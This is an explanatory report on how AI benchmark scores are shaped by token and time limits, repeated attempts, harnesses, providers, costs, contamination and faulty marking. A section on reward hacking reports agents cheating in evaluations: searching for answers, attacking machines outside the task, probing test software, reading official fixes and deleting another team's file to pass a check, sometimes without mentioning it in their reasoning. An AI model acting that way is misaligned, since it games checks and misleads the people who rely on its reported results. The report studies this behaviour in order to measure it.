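Testers can detect the problem by counting how many answers hit the limit. In Verma's runs without reasoning, 59.2% of answers hit a limit of 256 tokens, and accuracy was about 52%. At 512 tokens, 3.0% hit the limit and accuracy was about 92%. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of 1,319 answers, none of them from wrong to right. The average answer grew by just three tokens, so a generous limit takes little extra computation on a task like this. Verma recommends reporting the limit, the actual answer lengths, the share of answers cut off, and the rules for stopping.

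Unlike people, models usually can't see the clock and hurry when time is short, so Ma and colleagues gave them a tool that reports the elapsed time. The researchers measured how long each model took on a question without a limit, then allowed it three quarters of that time and counted late answers as wrong.

| Model | On time, MATH | Correct, MATH | On time, AIME | Correct, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
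| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| TimelyLM-8B | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |

MATH and AIME both consist of competition mathematics problems. Nearly every MATH answer that arrived on time was correct, so the main difficulty was finishing. GPT-5.1 used a tool on only 8% of the MATH problems, so it mostly worked without checking the time. TimelyLM-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to manage its time, finished many more AIME problems than the original. Its accuracy rose much less, because AIME problems are harder and rushing produced wrong answers.

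These time limits are measured in seconds on particular machines, so the same model on faster chips would finish more answers on time without managing its time any better.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, models do worse when they think for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find such cases. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. In its reasoning, it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the question.

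DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell more steeply, from 70% to 30%, as its answers got longer on questions with five distractions. But the researchers found this drop by sorting several answers to each question by length. The longest answers may be long because the model was already confused, in which case the extra reasoning didn't cause the mistakes. When the researchers controlled the reasoning budget, R1 showed no such drop, while Claude Opus 4 still did. The evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes is therefore much stronger for Claude Opus 4.

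Gema and colleagues found no such declines on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and these models are now more than a year old. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, a newer model, Grok 4.3, scored 92.9% at high effort and 93.1% at low effort, a difference too small to show that the extra reasoning hurt performance.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asked six open models for their answers at many points during their reasoning. By the end, average accuracy was 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points below its peak, depending on the model. These losses are probably somewhat overstated, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be high partly by luck. Most of the later steps changed nothing, so overthinking usually just wastes computation.

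### What a human baseline has to report

A comparison between AI and people should describe the human test in as much detail as the AI test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, and how the developer recruited them. It also asks for the test conditions (including pay), a measure of uncertainty, and any important differences from the AI test. Pay matters because people on a flat hourly rate may have little reason to persist with a hard problem unless they also get a bonus for correct answers.

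Published human baselines often omit test conditions. *HumanVQA* found that, of 49 human baselines for image benchmarks, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. A person with a small or blurry screen may fail a visual test for reasons unrelated to ability.

The meaning of a comparison between AI and people depends on who takes part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about general human ability. PaperBench used PhD-level specialists, a better match for a claim about replacing researchers. The same AI score could be above the average for the representative sample and far below the average for the specialists.

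A comparison should also state which tools people could use, especially whether they could use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* compares its own baseline with METR's. METR timed professionals with about five years of experience on average, and those who did the RE-Bench tasks could use language models. The WeirdML baseline is for a typical AI researcher without AI help. Language models estimated its times, and there were no measured human times to check them against. AI help shortens the time a person needs for a task, so the same model gets a shorter time horizon.

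## What do repeated attempts, feedback and custom software add?

Testers count repeated attempts in different ways. Cline kept each model's best score on every Olympiad problem, while PaperBench kept the best human attempt at each paper but averaged o1's attempts. The best of several scores is never lower than their average and can be several times as high. A user benefits from the difference only if someone can tell which attempt was the good one.

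### The chance of at least one right answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, so it gets the question wrong with probability $1 - p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them are wrong is $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model is right 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Someone who asks the model only once still has a 20% chance of getting a correct answer.

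Real attempts are rarely independent in this sense, because some tasks are much harder for a model than others. A model might have a 40% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and no chance of solving any in the other. Its average would also be 20%, but ten attempts per task would let it solve only about 50% of the benchmark, since it would solve almost all of the first half and none of the second. Putting a benchmark average into the formula therefore gives too high a figure.

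McFadyen and colleagues measured how much separate attempts help when the total number of tokens stays the same. On FrontierMath, a single run with 10 million tokens solved 62.5% of the problems, averaged over the six models. Ten runs with 1 million tokens each solved 65.3%, counting a problem as solved if at least one run solved it. A single 1-million-token run succeeds about half the time. If it had that same chance on every problem, ten independent runs would have solved nearly all of them, but the short runs mostly failed on the same problems.

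Splitting the budget helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the score rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. Each question needs only a short answer, so a tenth of the budget is enough for a serious attempt. Some newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

A company whose agent handles customer requests cares more about the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, which evaluators write as pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this equals $p^k$. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a case from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where a success rate of 60% on one run fell to 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed. Independent attempts would have given less than 2%, so the agent evidently succeeded reliably on some tasks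 and hardly ever on others. That pattern is better for a company that can find out which tasks the agent handles reliably.

### When something has to choose

If a user picks one of the model's ten answers at random, the chance of a correct one is back to 20%. To do better, the user needs some way to recognize a good answer. Yang and colleagues split the success rate into two factors:

$$P(S) = P(O) \, P(S \mid O)$$

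$O$ means that at least one of the answers is correct, and $S$ means that the submitted answer is correct. $P(O)$ is pass@k. $P(S \mid O)$ measures how well the selection works when at least one answer is correct. If a checker finds a correct answer in half of those cases, the 89% in the example falls to about 45%.

With formal proofs, Lean can do this selection almost perfectly, so pass@k is close to what a mathematician would get.

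### Submitting again, with and without feedback

A model can also submit several answers within one run, building on its earlier work instead of starting over. McFadyen and colleagues compared the first answer in each run with the best one. In half of the runs, the harness gave the model each answer's score, which is called correctness feedback.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain |
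|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

The gains are in percentage points. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as a success if it reached the median best score of 0.38.

Feedback clearly raised the final success rate on only two of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback roughly doubled the score from the first answer to the best. Most of this gain took 12 or 13 submissions, a process McFadyen and colleagues describe as a long search made up of many short attempts. Feedback lets a model rule out a convincing wrong answer and try another, when it might otherwise have stopped there.

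I don't think the larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much evidence about practical use, because anyone who could tell the model its answer was wrong would usually know the right one already. Feedback is more realistic in programming, where the user can run the code. It also reduced the number of submissions needed on TerminalBench, where models reached 90% of their gain within five submissions, compared with 14 without feedback.

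Scoring the best submission can also give credit for an answer that the user never sees. Suppose a model drafts medical advice three times in a run, and the drafts score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.35. The run counts as 0.50, but a patient who reads the final draft gets the one that scored 0.35. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so its results fell the most when only the first or last submission counted. SWE-Bench Pro results didn't fall at all, because the models kept a correct solution once they had it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

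Whether revision pays depends on how good the first answers are. If $p$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils, Yang and colleagues give the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

If revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 5 percentage points. A model that starts at 80% loses 4, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose.

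### Mathematics, programming and agent tasks compared

The October 2026 study by Yang and colleagues compared a single answer from each of its five low-cost models with three alternatives:

- Two attempts, with a simple rule for choosing. In programming, the software kept the program that passed more of the examples in the problem statement.
- Three attempts, after which the model read all three and chose one.
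- One attempt, which the model then criticized and revised.

| Kind of task | Two attempts | Three attempts and a judge | Criticize and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Workflows in apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The figures are average changes, in percentage points, compared with a single answer. Only two of the models had context windows large enough for the revision method, and each model tried each task once per method.

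Most of the 8.6-point loss in programming with extra attempts came from the selection step. GLM-5 solved 66 of the 100 problems when it answered once. With extra attempts, it wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, the selection step returned no valid choice, which counted as a failure.

Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the saved programs. The judging step had produced 376 correct submissions out of 500. Keeping the first available program whenever the judge returned nothing raised the total to 437. Choosing by the public examples gave a correct submission in 453 of the 457 cases where at least one saved program was correct, and cut the cost by 12% to 49% because it needed no judge. Yang and colleagues chose these rules after the results were in and applied them to old answers, so the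 totals show how many correct submissions the original judging step lost more reliably than they predict the results of a new test.

The judge had some value on mathematics problems, which come with no examples to run. Together with the rule for failed judgments, it gave 186 correct submissions on 292 sets of answers. A majority vote among the same answers gave 182 and cost 12% to 21% less. The difference in correct submissions is small enough to be due to chance.

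Agents can't discard a bad attempt so easily, because their actions change files and accounts, so they drafted several plans and carried out only one. This lowered the average on app workflows, but it is weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps, because MiniMax M2.5 failed in the planning stages on 159 of 160 workflows and GPT-OSS-120B on 117. The revision result is more informative, and it was also negative. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of the 160 workflows on its own and 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps.

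Switching to a better model can also improve results more than extra attempts do, and for less money. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 with one answer each, at 5 cents per problem. Three attempts and a judge raised this to 52 but cost 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer each, at 10 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half price, the three attempts would have cost slightly less than Claude but still solved five fewer problems. In programming, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one answer per problem was the cheapest option and among the best, solving 99 of 100 problems for just over a cent each.

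### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model can change its score as much as extra attempts do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and their score depends on whether they finish and how few actions they take. People can solve all the games.

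*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. The standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. The model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and summarizes the history when it gets long.

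ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs for the previous version, released in September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

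With the adapter, the model scored higher with no reasoning than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness, and it cost less at every effort level. On games the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens because the model could reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences between effort levels with the adapter could easily be due to chance.

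GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the discount on stored input is larger. If it used as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra at high effort, a run with the adapter would cost at most about $15,000. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

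OpenAI defended the adapted setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the official harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that because the company trains and deploys its models to keep their private reasoning, a harness that discards it after each move tests the model in a condition customers don't use. In OpenAI's own runs, turning on both memory features tripled the model's score.

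ARC Prize replied that testing every model the same way, without provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When every model has the same interface, a difference in score can't come from one company's better memory software. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Since GPT-6 Astra, it has reported both results and labeled them separately.

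I think the adapted setup better shows what a customer would get, while the standard setup better tests how well a model selects what to write down. Neither setup exactly matches the human test. In the standard setup, a model has notes but no memory of its earlier reasoning, whereas the human players had no notes but could remember their reasoning.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, which appears to use the adapter scores, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% to Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72%.

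Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

### Prompts, settings and providers

Less visible choices also change scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarizes Epoch AI's analysis of these choices in models from 2025. Four popular testing programs for GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, word the questions differently and use different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. One program sets it to 0, another to 0.5 and another to 1. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration.

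The harness mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Changing it moved scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

The largest differences came from the API provider, the company whose servers run the model. Anyone may host an open model, and Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers. Its score ranged from below 40% to around 80%. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies, allowed fewer tokens than advertised, or passed on settings incorrectly. These faults tended to affect newer models more, so a test in the week of an open model's release is especially likely to understate its ability.

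A careful buyer would therefore test an open model through the provider they intend to use. But a researcher can't use a score of 40% from a faulty server to judge what the model itself can do.

### What the tests now cost

Testers could settle many of these uncertainties by running each model several times with several harnesses, but agent benchmarks have become expensive, according to prices Hugging Face collected in April 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on one pass through nine benchmarks with nine models. A single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench cost about $9,500 per agent, including over $1,300 for a language model to grade the work.

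Agents that cost more to run often scored no higher. On Online Mind2Web, where agents use websites, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another got 42% for $171. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% at a cost of $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

Repeating every run eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and a PaperBench evaluation would cost more than $75,000. With shorter tests, researchers have cut the computing for benchmarks of simple questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best method so far cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task is long and its result varies from run to run.

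These prices affect independent testers most. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but every published run of GPT-6 Astra cost more, so the cap evidently has exceptions. University groups may not be able to make such exceptions, which leaves much of the most expensive testing to the companies that sell the models.

Hugging Face recommends that testers publish complete records of their runs in a shared format, so that others don't have to pay for the same test again. Yang and colleagues showed how useful saved answers can be when they reran them and found dozens of lost solutions without generating any new programs. But testing a model with another harness or more tokens still means paying for new runs, because saved runs can't show how it would have behaved under those conditions.

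## What do fixed problems and automatic marking leave out?

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but it doesn't correct for leaked questions, faulty marking, or tasks unlike the work the score is supposed to represent. Most benchmarks keep the same problems for years and use a program to mark the answers. This makes testing cheap and lets anyone compare a new model with an old one. It also means scores can rise without the models getting better at the work.

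### How a fixed set of problems goes stale

A benchmark's creators usually publish the problems so that others can run them. Copies spread through web pages, papers and code repositories, and a developer who collects training text from the web may pick them up accidentally. Developers often filter out test questions by looking for runs of identical words, but this misses rewordings and translations. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on such variants matched far larger models.

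Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by choosing the version that scores highest. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries them all on the same 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average nearly 83% by luck. The real effect is probably smaller because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, but a company may try many more than ten.

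Automatic marking also narrows the choice of problems. A program can easily mark a number, a multiple-choice letter or code that comes with tests, so benchmark creators look for problems with those kinds of answers. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) cites models that were near human level on the AIME, a mathematics contest that asks only for final numbers, but scored below 25% on proofs from the 2025 US national olympiad. The AIME scores did not reveal this weakness. AI systems have since learned to write such proofs, as the perfect scores at the 2026 IMO show.

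A saturated benchmark, on which models score near the maximum, can hide large differences between them. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older test of materials science, but were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder benchmark for materials research.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that, because of leaks and saturation, much of a benchmark's useful information comes from the few problems that are still hard and that models haven't seen. If two models solve the same 90 of 100 questions, any difference between their scores has to come from the other ten. If three of those are marked against wrong answers, only seven useful questions are left, and a lead of one or two points could easily be luck.

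### Scores on old and new problems

Researchers can measure score inflation by writing new problems as hard as the old ones and checking whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the new problems without help from any language model, and the 1,205 problems that passed the checks became GSM1k.

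The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They then asked people to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, and they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

When Zhang and colleagues tested models in mid-2024, accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorization. But even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved over half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorized the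 answers.

More recent work on harder mathematics is less reassuring. Hao and colleagues took 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a US university contest, and made five altered versions of each. Four only rename the variables, for instance with unrelated nouns or random letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. In a 1938 problem about a buoy, for example, one cone replaces two, and the solution follows the same five steps.

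All 18 models that Hao and colleagues tested were less accurate on the altered problems. Renaming variables lowered accuracy only a little, but changing the setting lowered it much more, and the drop was still large for the strongest models. Most of the older problems had existed only in scanned books, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain much of the drop. The models seem to have had trouble applying a familiar plan in an unfamiliar setting.

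Some rewritten problems may also be harder than the originals. The original buoy problem has a neat answer, two fifths of the square root of five, while the answer to the rewritten version is a root of a cubic equation. Showing a model the start of an expert's solution helped a lot when renaming had caused the failure, but only a little when the setting had changed. The researchers interpret this as a failure to carry the plan over, but mistakes in harder algebra near the end would produce the same pattern.

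*MathAdv* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in systems that write formal proofs. Most of them solved the original problem but failed an equivalent rewrite more often than they did the reverse, although there were few cases.

Rewording a question is a weaker test than changing its setting. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on 200 GSM8K problems and 200 science questions, and on rewordings with the same facts and answers. They found no sign that having seen the published wording before improved the models' results on it.

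They then tested how much this method can miss by deliberately training four models on 100 of the GSM8K problems. The training raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewordings not used in training. Comparing the two wordings shows only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the inflation. That share is uncertain (interval 50% to 113%), but a model can clearly pass such an audit and still have an inflated score.

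By 2024, the gap had nearly closed for leading models on grade-school arithmetic, but Hao and colleagues found that it did not close as models got stronger on Putnam problems with changed settings. All of these studies predate the models of November 2026, so they don't show how large the gap is now. AI settled open problems in 2026, which shows that strong models can succeed where there is no answer to memorize, but it doesn't show how much of a particular benchmark score comes from memory.

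### The failure of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming until leaked answers and faulty marking undermined it. Each task comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the model's fix resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500.

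OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, up only six points in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what was described. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

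About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so there may be more flawed ones.

A model can pass a flawed task if it has already learned the hidden requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly stated in the description. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled this parameter from a later release of the software.

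OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models for details of the tasks, to test what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after a short hint. OpenAI published these examples without counting how many tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't work out how much memorization affected the scores.

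OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers in a separate review identified 249.

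A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Memory doesn't have to explain all of these passes, because some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. A model might also get the official fix from the test machine, as Sun and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol had done.

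*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA as newer benchmarks that may replace the SWE-bench family. Better tests still won't show whether an AI's code is good enough to use, since METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject many changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A marking program checks only what its creators specified, such as a number, a file or a test result. An agent can therefore pass without doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only for the test inputs. This is called reward hacking because developers train models by rewarding them for passing similar checks. A model that finds a loophole during training gets the same reward as one that does the task.

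AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in some runs. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task, or probed the test software for the answer. According to a Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 attempts in 475 runs).

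These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it believes that no successful cheating has affected the published results. Asking the models instead would be unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading only their reasoning would also miss cases, since they often cheated without mentioning it there.

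In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full range of results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
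| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's. But uncertainty of that size could not explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

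These rates matter when nobody has checked the transcripts behind a score. Let $R$ be the reported success rate, $C$ the share of all runs with cheating, and $A$ the share in which the agent passed without cheating. Even if every cheating run counted as a pass,

$$R - C \le A \le R$$

Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both score 70% on an unaudited benchmark. If they cheated there as often as in Gray Swan's scenarios, Astra would have solved between 69.2% and 70% of the tasks without cheating, and Flash between 7.2% and 70%. Astra's score would need almost no correction, but Flash's would be weak evidence of what the model can do.

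Gray Swan's rates can't be used to correct real scores this way, though, because other benchmarks offer different opportunities to cheat. Some of the cheating also breaks a rule without faking the result. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This freed the space, so a program that checks only the available space would have passed the agent.

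Cheating rates also vary between benchmarks and between versions of a model. In runs examined by Shi, one of DeepSWE's creators, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the official fix from the project's history 25% of the time and GPT models never did, according to a summary of Shi's talk by the conference organizer AI Engineer. But GPT-5.6 Sol often read the official fix in Sun and colleagues' tests, so a buyer can't rely on a developer's earlier record.

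### New contest papers, private sets and renewed problems

A new contest paper protects well against leaks, because a model released before the contest can't have trained on it. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on contests as they came out. Many did better on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one, often by 10% to 20%, which suggests that they had trained on the older problems.

Even new contest papers may contain old ideas. *MathArena* found problems online closely resembling eight from the 2025 AIME. Those eight were mostly easier problems, and the overlap did not change the overall results. Difficulty also varies from year to year, and each paper is new only to models released before it.

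Private test sets, such as Gray Swan's benchmarks, keep their questions out of public training data. But anyone testing a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back some extra problems in case the others leaked. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find broken tasks like those in the public SWE-bench sets.

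*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one of them. Contamination can also arise during a run, so a benchmark's creators can't certify in advance that every run will be free of it. Whoever publishes a score is in the best position to disclose what happened during the run.

Regularly replacing the problems limits memorization and tuning, but only if the new problems differ enough from the old ones. Opoku and Banahene cite a comparison of 20 ways to update a benchmark, in which none of the methods that kept the meaning of the questions made the results significantly more resistant to contamination across all the benchmarks.

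Writing entirely new problems is more effective, but it makes old and new scores harder to compare. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and regularly renewed ones for judging the newest models. New problems don't prevent faulty marking or cheating, so testers still have to check the tasks and read transcripts.

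Under all three remedies, someone has also decided what needs solving, collected the relevant material and defined what counts as success before the model receives the problem. In ordinary software work, these steps can be a large part of the job. Raykar (2025), in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, finds that the benchmarks are much less messy than the way people write software. An 80% score on SWE-bench does not mean that Claude succeeds at the first attempt on 80% of the tasks Raykar gives it.

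Fixing a benchmark can make it even less like real work. Many SWE-bench tasks come from long discussions between a project's maintainers and contributors. OpenAI's auditors reasonably treat a vague description as a flaw, because the model can't ask for clarification. But a programmer who gets a vague request at work has to find out what the person needs, and a benchmark with only clear descriptions doesn't test whether a model can do that.

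## Do test scores carry over to software and other office work?

Software gives the most direct check on whether scores carry over, because a project's maintainers can review an AI's code as they would a colleague's. They accept much less of it than passes automatic tests.

### Maintainers reviewing AI code

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who approve changes to an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

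The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these, so METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and maintainers approve 25 of its changes, its adjusted rate is 37%, which is 23 points below its test score.

The real gap averaged 24 points, or 35 without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

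The models got one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Other conditions favored the models. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and the human fixes for these issues averaged only about 17 lines.

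METR also found weak signs that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best when released. So the study gives good evidence of a gap in 2025 but almost none about whether the gap has since grown or closed.

### Developers working with and without AI

AI could save a developer time even when a maintainer would reject its draft, since the developer might fix the flaws quickly. METR tested whether AI saves time in a randomized trial, published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

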